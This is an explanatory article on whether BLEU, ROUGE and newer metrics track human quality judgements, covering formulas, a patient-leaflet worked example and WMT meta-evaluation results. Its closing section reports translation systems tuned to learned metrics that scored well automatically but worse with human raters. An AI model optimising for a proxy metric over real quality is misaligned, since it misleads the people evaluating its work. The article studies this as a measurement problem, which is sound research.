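# Do BLEU, ROUGE and CLIP similarity track output quality? Where automatic metrics and human judgement disagree

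## What do BLEU and ROUGE compute, and what counts as quality?

BLEU, ROUGE and CLIP similarity are automatic metrics, which give a generated text or image a quality score without a person reading or viewing it. BLEU and ROUGE compare a generated text with one that a person wrote. Researchers use BLEU mostly for machine translation and ROUGE mostly for summaries. CLIP similarity measures how close together a neural network places an image and a text. In published evaluations, researchers use all three in place of human judgement and usually treat a higher score as evidence of a better system.

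People score text automatically because human rating is expensive and too slow for developers who change a system every day. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation trials, would take more than 3,000 hours. For translation, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, timed professional annotators at about 49 seconds per paragraph with a detailed rating method. At that rate, rating their test set of 2,691 translated paragraphs once would take roughly 37 hours for a single pair of languages.

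Human ratings are also hard to compare across studies. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) asks whether a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 means the same as a 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. BLEU, which the same team developed at IBM, runs in seconds and gives the same score each time.

The candidate is the generated output being scored. The reference is a human-written text for the same input, such as a professional translation of the same sentence. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "before eating" is a 2-gram.

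### BLEU

BLEU is based on the idea that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is. The first step is to calculate four precision scores, p₁ to p₄. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

BLEU credits an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, the candidate "the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces that precision to 2/4.

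Precision also favours short candidates, since a system can output only the few words it is sure of. The brevity penalty (BP) corrects for this. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference:

BP = 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so that 0.25 appears as 25.

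Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set. It adds up the clipped counts from all sentences before dividing, and computes the brevity penalty from total lengths. If a sentence has several references, BLEU clips each n-gram's count at the highest count in any one reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate.

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes BLEU as a set of methods with different settings, which papers often leave out. Without those settings, scores from two papers are not safely comparable. Post took one system's output from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event at which teams submit systems and people rate the results, and varied only how the text was split into words. The German–English score changed by as much as 1.8 points out of 100, more than many papers claim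 as an improvement. In English–Finnish, adding a second reference translation raised the same system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Post's tool, SacreBLEU, applies its own word splitting and prints the settings with the score.

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU to help developers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" (quoted in Reiter's 2018 paper, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*). Reiter likens BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as viral load, which can be used to judge an AIDS drug instead of how long and how well patients live. Doctors can rely on a surrogate only once studies have shown that it predicts the outcome they care about.

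### ROUGE

Lin carried the idea over to summaries. ROUGE is a package of several measures, of which ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L matter most here.

ROUGE-N began as a measure of recall: the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. Recall suits summaries because a common fault is leaving something out. Evaluations now often report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

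F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses 2-grams. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this subsequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision.

Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, "the gunman", so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal. Under ROUGE-L, the first scores 0.75 because three of its four words match the reference in order. The second scores 0.5, which is still high for a sentence that reverses who kills whom. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not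 both.

Lin built ROUGE to estimate content coverage and compared it with human scores from the Document Understanding Conference. The judges there went through a human-written summary unit by unit and recorded how much of each unit the candidate summary covered. Lin's paper also lists coherence, conciseness, grammaticality and readability among the things people judge in a summary, but it tests ROUGE only on content.

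### A worked example

Suppose that a system has to translate a line from a patient leaflet.

- Reference: "the patient should not take the medicine before eating"
- Candidate A: "the patient should take the medicine before eating"
- Candidate B: "do not take this drug until you have had food"

Candidate A has lost the word "not" and tells the patient to do the opposite. Candidate B is right.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
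|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 8/8 | 2/10 |
| 2-gram precision | 6/7 | 1/9 |
| 3-gram precision | 4/6 | 0/8 |
| 4-gram precision | 2/5 | 0/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

All eight words of Candidate A occur in the reference. The only 2-gram that does not is "should take", where the candidate omits a word. The geometric mean of the four n-gram precisions is 0.69. The candidate is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, and BLEU is 0.61. For ROUGE-1, precision is 8/8 and recall is 8/9.

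Candidate B shares only the words "not" and "take" with the reference, and no 3-grams. Its 3-gram precision is therefore zero, which makes the product of the four precisions zero.

Such zeros are rare when BLEU pools the counts of a whole test set, but common in single sentences. Smoothing replaces them with small positive values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compared seven smoothing methods. All seven improved BLEU's agreement with people on individual sentences, and the choice between them hardly affected comparisons of whole systems. Replacing each zero match count with 0.1 gives Candidate B a BLEU of 0.04. Using 1/2 for the first zero and 1/4 for the next gives 0.08, and adding one to the matches and totals for 2-grams and longer gives 0.15. None of these three methods fixes the example, and the add-one method also raises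 Candidate A's score, to 0.66.

### Why the wrong translation wins

Both formulas measure quality as similarity to the reference. This fails for Candidate B because most sentences have many good translations, and the reference is only one of them. Adding references only partly fixes the problem. If a second reference read "do not take this medicine until you have eaten", Candidate B's score would rise from 0 to 0.38, but Candidate A's would stay at 0.61, so the dangerous translation would still score higher.

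Comparing an output with a reference also assumes that the human-written reference is better. Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that language models now sometimes write better than the people who supply the references. In those cases, an output may differ from the reference because it is better.

Both formulas also give every word the same weight. Dropping the second "the" from the reference, instead of "not", gives "the patient should not take medicine before eating", which is a correct translation. Its precisions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, and it is eight words long, so its BLEU is 0.61 and its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.94. Candidate A, which is missing "not", has exactly the same scores.

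A common ROUGE option, removing stopwords (very frequent words such as "the" and "of"), makes this worse. Lin found that removing them usually improved agreement with human judges, but many stopword lists include "not". With such a list, Candidate A becomes identical to the reference and scores a perfect 1.

It is fairer to judge BLEU over thousands of sentences than on one, because the good paraphrases it penalizes and the errors it misses may even out. These distortions largely cancel when the systems being compared paraphrase about equally often and lose negations about equally often, so the better system may still score higher. But a system that paraphrases more freely than the other will have a lower average even when its translations are just as good.

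### Dimensions of quality

These scores stand in for human judgement of several qualities. Fluency means the text reads as natural, grammatical language. Accuracy, which translation researchers also call adequacy, means it says what the source says. Relevance means a summary or an answer selects what matters, and coherence means its sentences fit together logically. Usefulness means readers can do what they need to do with the text.

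These can come apart. Candidate A is fluent and inaccurate. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the main finding.

A single score can track several qualities only if they rise and fall together, as Papineni and colleagues observed. In their French and Spanish tests, BLEU with short n-grams agreed better with ratings of adequacy, and BLEU with long n-grams agreed better with ratings of fluency. Single words predicted adequacy best. Limiting BLEU to n-grams of up to four words therefore also affects which quality it favours.

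The balance between these qualities has shifted since 2002. Reiter (2026) notes that text from language models is almost always fluent, so readability ratings no longer separate good systems from bad ones, and evaluators now look more at accuracy, omissions and fit to the context. Word-overlap metrics are poorly suited to this change, because one wrong word in a fluent sentence is the kind of error that lowers a BLEU or ROUGE score least.

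Usefulness gets the least attention. Only one of the 34 papers in Reiter's 2018 review compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task. Reiter's 2026 paper describes a medical study in which language models handled health queries well when given the scenario directly, but much worse when real people asked, often describing things in a confused way.

### How people rate quality

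The oldest method is to rate the text on a scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used one from 0 to 6, where 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 4 means that most of the meaning survives, and 0 means nonsense. WMT adopted a scale of 0 to 100, known as direct assessment, in 2017. Scales are quick to use, and raters need little training. But people use them differently, so a study needs many ratings to get a stable average, and readers can't tell from a score what is wrong with the text.

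In side-by-side comparisons, raters judge which of two or more outputs is better. WMT ranked systems this way from 2008 to 2016 because it took less effort than scoring adequacy and fluency separately, and raters agreed more often. However, a preference doesn't show how much better one output is, and the preferred translation may still be poor.

The third approach is to have people mark the errors. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is, despite its name, a method for human raters. In the version that Freitag and colleagues set out, professional translators highlight up to five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence or a paragraph. They give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. The penalties are:

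- 5 points for a major error
- 1 point for a minor error
- 0.1 points for minor punctuation
- 25 points for a segment too garbled to analyse
- nothing for a matter of taste.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with telling systems apart. An MQM rater would very likely mark one major accuracy error in Candidate A, for a penalty of 5, and none in Candidate B.

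Kocmi and colleagues paid double for the trained experts that MQM needs, and proposed a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark each error as major or minor, without a category, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their own marks in view. In a test on English–German, ESA took about 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM. Both methods put 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier, independent round of MQM ratings. One language pair is weak evidence, but WMT has since adopted ESA. In 2025, raters used it for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The guidance for the ESA slider described 0% as "broken", 33% as "flawed", 66% as "good" and 100% as "perfect". *Contrastive ESA* (2026) extends the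 method to several translations at once, which restores some of the side-by-side comparison.

Human rankings can change with the rating method and the raters. In 2020, WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked one set of human English–German translations last out of ten entries. Professional translators using MQM ranked the same set third, behind two other sets of human translations.

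Even experts using the same method differ. Annotators in the earlier MQM round marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53 in the same material. When MQM annotators repeated their own work two months later, their new error marks overlapped with their old ones in only about 30% of cases. A claim that a metric "agrees with people" is therefore incomplete without a description of who those people were and what they had to do.

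### Metrics that do more than count words

Newer metrics are designed to avoid relying on exact word matches. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore compare words by the vectors that a language model assigns to them in context, so "drug" can count as a match for "medicine". Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the rating of a new output. A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate an output, often without a reference. Reiter (2026) finds that model judges seem to work well for some tasks and poorly for others, and that many researchers use them without checking which kind their task is.

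## How is a metric's agreement with human judgement measured?

To test a metric, researchers take outputs that people have already rated, score them with the metric, and compare the two sets of scores. WMT has done this every year since 2007, so most of the methods come from translation, but the same statistics work for summaries and images.

Researchers compare metric scores with human judgements at two levels. At the system level, they average each system's scores over a whole test set and compare the averages. At the segment level, they compare individual outputs for the same input, such as ten translations of one sentence.

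### Comparing whole systems

Suppose that five translation systems have these average scores:

| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 72 |
| B | 31 | 71 |
| C | 32 | 70 |
| D | 33 | 69 |
| E | 10 | 30 |

BLEU correctly places E last, but it puts the other four in exactly the wrong order. Four common statistics give very different pictures of this result:

| Statistic | Question it answers | All five systems | Without E |
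|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How close do the scores lie to a straight line? | 0.98 | −1 |
| Spearman correlation | How similar are the two rankings? | 0 | −1 |
| Kendall correlation | Do correctly ordered pairs outnumber wrongly ordered ones? | −0.2 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | What share of pairs does the metric order correctly? | 4/10 | 0/6 |

With x for a system's BLEU score, y for its human score and x̄ and ȳ for the averages, Pearson correlation is:

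r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

System E is 17.2 points below the average BLEU score and 32.4 below the average human score. The product of these differences is 557, out of a total of 692 in the numerator, so the order of the other four systems hardly affects the result.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, so E counts as only one place below the next system, however bad it is. Kendall correlation is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. If there are no ties, it equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1, so the two measures carry the same information. Accuracy is easier to interpret, as long as the reader remembers that guessing would score about 0.5.

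Rank correlation ignores the size of differences between systems, so swapping two nearly equal systems counts as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. Partly for this reason, WMT replaced Spearman correlation with Pearson in 2014. It moved to pairwise accuracy in 2021 because people mainly use metrics to choose between two systems.

### Outliers in real data

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found the same problem in WMT's 2019 results. Across 22 English–German systems, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with human scores, which fell to 0.81 when two outlying systems were removed. The correlation for YiSi-2, an embedding metric that compares the translation with the source, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so it had almost no linear relationship with human scores among the other 20 systems.

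Outliers can also hide agreement. In Gujarati–English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when Mathur and colleagues removed one system. They advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because giving a poor system a badly wrong score is a real error.

To find outliers, they measure each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of these distances. They remove any system whose result is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example above, the median score is 70 and the median distance is 1, so E's result is −27. With an ordinary standard deviation, it would be only −1.8, because E itself inflates the standard deviation.

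Correlations computed over only a few systems are unstable, even without outliers. Among German–English systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the top four and 1 for those ranked second to fifth. Some researchers had taken such drops as evidence that metrics fail on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues found similar swings among weak systems and concluded that there was too little data to tell whether metrics do worse on strong ones.

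### Allowing for uncertainty

Pairwise accuracy treats a lead that could be chance in the same way as a clear one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy to correct this. It is the average, over all pairs of systems, of:

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p comes from a permutation test. For each sentence, the test randomly swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them as they are, and then recomputes the difference between the systems' averages. It does this 1,000 times, and p is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the real one. A p near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a p near 1 means it is clearly worse, and a p of 0.5 means the scores don't show which is better.

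Suppose p is 0.45 for the human scores and 0.55 for the metric. The two systems are nearly tied on both measures but ranked in opposite orders, so ordinary accuracy is 0 for this pair and soft accuracy is 0.90. If p is 0.01 for the human scores and 0.40 for the metric, the rankings match but the metric shows no clear difference between the systems. Ordinary accuracy is then 1, and soft accuracy is 0.61.

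Soft accuracy also separates metrics better. On English–German data from 2022, with 14 systems, 21 metrics had only 11 different pairwise accuracies but 21 different soft accuracies. WMT adopted the soft version in 2024. Its scores look high, however, because a metric with a p of 0.5 for every pair, which does not separate any two systems, would still score at least 0.5.

### Comparing individual outputs

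Agreement is usually much lower for individual outputs than for whole systems. Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics submitted to WMT in 2020 with expert MQM ratings. For English–German, the average Kendall correlation was 0.64 at the system level and 0.23 at the segment level. For Chinese–English, it was 0.44 and 0.30.

Much of the gap comes from averaging. Suppose the metric's score difference between two systems averages 1 point in favor of the better one, with a standard deviation of 20 points across sentences. The better system then scores higher on only about 52% of sentences. Over 2,000 sentences, the standard deviation of the average difference is 20/√2000, or 0.45 points, so the better system gets the higher average score almost 99% of the time.

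Averaging scores over many sentences cancels out a metric's errors only if the errors are unrelated from one sentence to the next. If a metric consistently marks down one system's style, a larger test set makes the wrong result look more certain. A metric that ranks systems well may still be unreliable for finding the bad sentences in a document or choosing the best of several drafts.

Ties matter more at this level too. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same segment had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither contained an error. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed an accuracy that counts ties:

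accuracy with ties = (pairs in the right order + pairs tied in both sets of scores) / all pairs

They illustrate it with six translations that have human error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. It matches the human ordering, including ties, on 14 of the 15 pairs, or 0.93. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It misses all six ties, so it matches on only 9 pairs, or 0.60. The versions of Kendall correlation that WMT used from 2010 to 2020 ignored human ties, and would have given the second metric 1 and the first 0.78.

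Metrics that output long decimals almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a cut-off, and choose for each metric the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy.

Accuracy with ties still ignores how large a score difference is. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes the score differences between translations of the same segment, pools them across all segments, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones. Severe errors then count for more than trivial ones, but a single extreme score can distort the result, as with any Pearson correlation. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports that WMT had adopted a version of PDP by 2026.

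### The ceiling set by the raters

Human ratings contain errors, so even a perfect metric would not agree with them completely. If the ratings put two close systems in the right order 80% of the time, a perfect metric would have a pairwise accuracy of 80%. A metric that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the raters', would have 74%, because it would agree with them when both are right (72%) and when both are wrong (2%). *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends publishing an estimate of the upper limit on agreement beside the metrics' results.

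The limit can be low for individual translations. In tests for *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 15.6 points. Translation experts used these scores to build a standard for which of two translations was better. On average, the annotators' choices matched that standard only 54.7% of the time. A model judge matched it 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did.

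Another way to estimate the limit is to treat a second round of human ratings as if it were a metric. This is possible for most language pairs in WMT's 2025 data, which include two ratings of each translation. Dilanni and Deutsch did it with 2023 data. For English–German, the two extra rounds of human ratings ranked fifth and eighth under accuracy with ties, behind several automatic metrics, but first and second under PDP. They count this in favour of PDP. Their argument assumes that people rate translations better than metrics do, which is part of what such tests are meant to find out.

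Experts also differ in how strict they are. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, the average penalty per segment ranged from 1.69 for the most lenient expert to 2.45 for the strictest. The averages for the seven machine translation systems ranged from 2.02 to 2.99. If different experts had rated different systems, strictness alone could have changed the ranking, so each expert rated the output of every system. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

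### When crowd workers and experts disagree

For Chinese–English in 2020, WMT's crowd workers ranked a set of human translations last out of nine entries, while professional translators using MQM ranked it second out of ten. Across the entries that both groups rated, their scores were negatively correlated.

The groups had also used different methods, with the crowd workers comparing each translation to a reference and the professionals working from the source. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate translations on the same scale of 0 to 6. The crowd workers' average scores for all ten entries fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and they ranked a machine translation system first. The professionals ranked both sets of human translations highest and that system seventh. For English–German, the professionals' averages covered a range four times as wide as the crowd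 workers'.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) suggests that crowd rating had seemed adequate because the studies supporting it used older, weaker translation systems, whose errors were presumably easier to spot.

The choice of raters changes which metrics look good. Almost all the metrics agreed with the experts better than WMT's human ratings did, so a metric could score lower for disagreeing with WMT's raters even when it was right. For Chinese–English, however, simple metrics such as BLEU and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.51 with WMT's crowd workers and only 0.34 with the experts. The crowd workers compared translations with a reference, as BLEU does, which may explain part of the difference. With so few systems, the difference could also be due to chance.

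### Sentinel metrics

A metric can also score well because the test is flawed. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced sentinel metrics to detect such flaws. These are neural networks trained on human ratings but given too little information to judge a translation: one receives only the source, another only the reference, and a third only the candidate translation. If any of them scores well, the test rewards something other than the ability to judge translation quality.

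The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't separate good translations from bad ones. When Dilanni and Deutsch pooled all the English–German scores from 2024 into one Pearson correlation, the sentinel still reached 0.26, compared with 0.15 for BLEU. It can score well this way by predicting which sentences are hard to translate, since most systems do worse on those. PDP removes this advantage by comparing only translations of the same sentence, and the sentinel scores 0 on it.

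On the same data, the source-only sentinel had an accuracy with ties of 0.429, only because people had tied about 43% of the pairs. BLEU's accuracy was 0.431. Without the sentinel for comparison, a reader might take BLEU's 43% as modest but real agreement.

The candidate-only sentinel can detect clumsy language, but it cannot check whether the meaning is right. It still ranked sixth of 26 metrics under accuracy with ties, ahead of COMET. Under PDP it fell to sixteenth but stayed ahead of BLEU and chrF. It also does well at the system level. In WMT results listed in *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024), its soft pairwise accuracy on literary text was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for BLEU.

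Some of this may be legitimate, because systems that write badly often translate badly too. But it means a metric can agree well with human judgement without measuring accuracy at all. Perrella and colleagues suspect that leading learned metrics may partly rely on such shortcuts, picked up from their training data.

### What a high correlation supports

People use correlations with human judgement to support three claims about a metric: that it separates good output from random or badly damaged output, that it ranks close competitors, and that it predicts whether an output will be useful in practice.

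A metric's ability to tell good output from bad is the easiest to establish. In the five-system example, all four correctly ordered pairs include System E. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested this ability by having language models damage human-written texts at six levels, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and checking whether metrics gave the more damaged texts lower scores. They then compared the resulting ranking of metrics with one based on human ratings. The correlation between the rankings was above 0.9 for some question-answering data but only 0.28 to 0.49 for English–Czech translation. They attribute the low correlation to the translation systems all being good and therefore hard to rank.

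An outlier also inflated the Czech–Ukrainian correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, which had seemed to be an exception. This time the outlier was a broken metric instead of a broken translation system. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it failed completely on Ukrainian, which made the metrics easier to rank.

Researchers have to test a metric on systems of similar quality to show that it can rank them. Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human judgements for every pair of systems within each language pair at WMT 2019. When two systems' BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 points, human raters found no significant difference more than half the time. Gains of 1 to 2 points, which are typical of published papers, matched a real improvement only about half the time.

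The result also depends on what kinds of output are compared. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the English–German systems, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with expert ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The experts rated the human translations clearly higher than the machine translations, but the metrics mostly did not.

A metric can rank outputs perfectly even when none of them is good enough to use. For example, it could correctly order three translations of a patient leaflet that all get the dose wrong. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics recognise translations in which experts found no errors, and found that they often overestimate or underestimate quality. WMT (2026) has since made this a separate task, in which systems identify translations that could be published without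 human review. This is closer to practical use than a ranking, but the correct answers still come from annotators marking errors, and finding out whether patients take the right dose would require a study of patients.

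## Does BLEU track the quality of machine translation?

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for translation, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly there. BLEU usually separates a clearly better system from a clearly worse one, but it is much less reliable for systems of similar quality, individual passages, and texts with poor reference translations. In 2022, the organizers of WMT's yearly test of metrics advised people to stop using BLEU. But in 2025, BLEU ranked systems better than COMET-22, one of the learned metrics meant to replace it.

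### The record up to 2022

In 2002, Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of Chinese–English news translations, three by machines and two by people. The correlation was 0.99 with raters who read only the English and 0.96 with raters who knew both languages. But a high correlation is easy to reach with only five sets, especially when the human translations are far better than the machine ones.

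Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their reasons is that BLEU ignores where in the sentence the matching n-grams occur. If a candidate is cut at every 2-gram that doesn't match the reference, rearranging the pieces loses no matches. A candidate with k words and b matching 2-grams has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders without lowering the score.

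Candidate A from the patient leaflet has eight words and six matching 2-grams, so it divides into two pieces. Swapping them gives "take the medicine before eating the patient should", and its BLEU is still 0.61. Callison-Burch and colleagues' example has 18 words and ten matching 2-grams, so it divides into eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, orders. Texts of very different quality can therefore share a BLEU score, but this doesn't prove that BLEU misranks real systems, because they don't shuffle their output like this.

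They also described two cases in which BLEU scores misrepresented the quality of real systems. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped to choose that entry's phrasing, so it was not fully automatic. BLEU scores also greatly understated the quality of Systran, a commercial system that translated with hand-written rules, compared with statistical systems. One likely reason is that statistical systems chose their output partly by how often word sequences occurred in human-written text, which makes matches with a reference more likely.

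In 2018, Reiter reviewed 284 correlations between BLEU and human ratings from 34 papers, sorting them by task and by whether the paper compared systems or individual texts. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to check whole translation systems during development, but not to evaluate individual texts, assess tasks other than translation, or test scientific hypotheses.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used a much larger collection of 2.3 million human ratings covering 4,380 systems. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU scores matched human judgements of which system was better 74.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for COMET. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led developers to deploy the wrong ones. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) subtitled their *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* "Stop Using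 BLEU" and judged neural metrics to be better and more robust.

### The 2025 results

In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and model judges with human ratings of about 20 translation systems in each of 16 language pairs. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs. BLEU couldn't score the other two, English–Italian and English–Maasai, because they had no references.

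The table gives averages over the 14 pairs with references. The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level figures are accuracy with ties.

| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | model judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | model judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding metric | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | overlap metric | 0.789 | 0.554 |
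| BLEU | overlap metric | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | embedding metric | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | check on the test | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | check on the test | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At the system level, BLEU was clearly better than COMET-22 and clearly worse than the best model judges. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret and gives nearly the same result, with BLEU at 76.7%, COMET-22 at 70.1% and GPT-4.1 at 84.9%. Almost a quarter of the time, someone choosing between two of these systems by BLEU would have picked the one people rated lower.

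To calculate soft accuracy, Lavie and colleagues averaged BLEU over segments, although BLEU's designers meant it to pool n-gram counts across the whole test set. One could object to this, but BLEU's result was almost the same with ordinary accuracy, which needs no such averaging.

BLEU's 76.7% is close to its 74.6% in *To Ship or Not to Ship*. COMET's result is 13 points lower than in that study, even though COMET-22 is a later version. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different systems and languages, but it suggests that COMET got worse on the newer data by more than BLEU improved.

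The segment-level results are harder to interpret. BLEU beat GPT-4.1, but so did the candidate-only sentinel, which can't check a translation's meaning. Ties probably explain much of this. The source-only sentinel is right only on ties, so its accuracy of 0.193 means that people rated about 19% of the pairs as ties. A metric that put every pair in a random order would get half of the other 81% right, for an accuracy of 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that, although it was one of the best metrics for ranking whole systems.

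A judge can get such a result by giving many translations the same round number. Deutsch and colleagues' method for handling ties can turn small differences in BLEU into ties, but it can't separate translations that a judge scored equally. The segment-level results are therefore weak evidence that BLEU scores individual passages better than GPT-4.1 does. BLEU's accuracy is also only 0.14 above that of random ordering.

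### Why COMET-22 fell behind BLEU

Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strong results surprising and suggest several possible causes, including harder and longer texts than in earlier years. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that, for news, speech and social media, they used a neural network to estimate how difficult each text would be to translate and kept the hardest ones. The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. The speech came from online videos, with automatic transcripts that contained errors. English segments averaged about 95 words in news and 145 in speech.

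This may have put COMET-22 at a disadvantage, because it was trained on ratings collected for WMT between 2017 and 2019. Seven of the 16 language pairs were also new to WMT's translation task in 2025. Longer segments may help BLEU, because a 100-word passage contains 97 4-grams and is much less likely than a short sentence to have no 4-gram match. To measure these effects, researchers would have to vary length or difficulty while holding the rest of the test constant.

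The systems also differed more in quality than in earlier years, which makes them easier to rank, as the five-system example showed, and may help explain why BLEU did well. But this should help COMET-22 too, so it can't explain why COMET-22 fell behind, unless COMET-22 was especially inaccurate on some of the added languages or systems.

The choice of inputs may also have favoured overlap metrics. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. An overlap metric can distinguish two translations only if their wording differs, and this selection removed many inputs that the systems had translated in nearly the same words.

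Lavie and colleagues could directly test one more explanation, which is that many developers now use learned metrics to improve their systems, for example as a reward during training. Some systems also generate several translations and output the one predicted to be best. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which is based on automatic metrics, warns that it might favour these systems.

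The human ratings supported this. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a submitted system, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that it did considerably worse than the top systems in the human ratings.

Lavie and colleagues measured the effect on the metrics by repeating the system-level test with only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to a metric. Most of these were general-purpose language models and public translation services.

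| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be metric-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |

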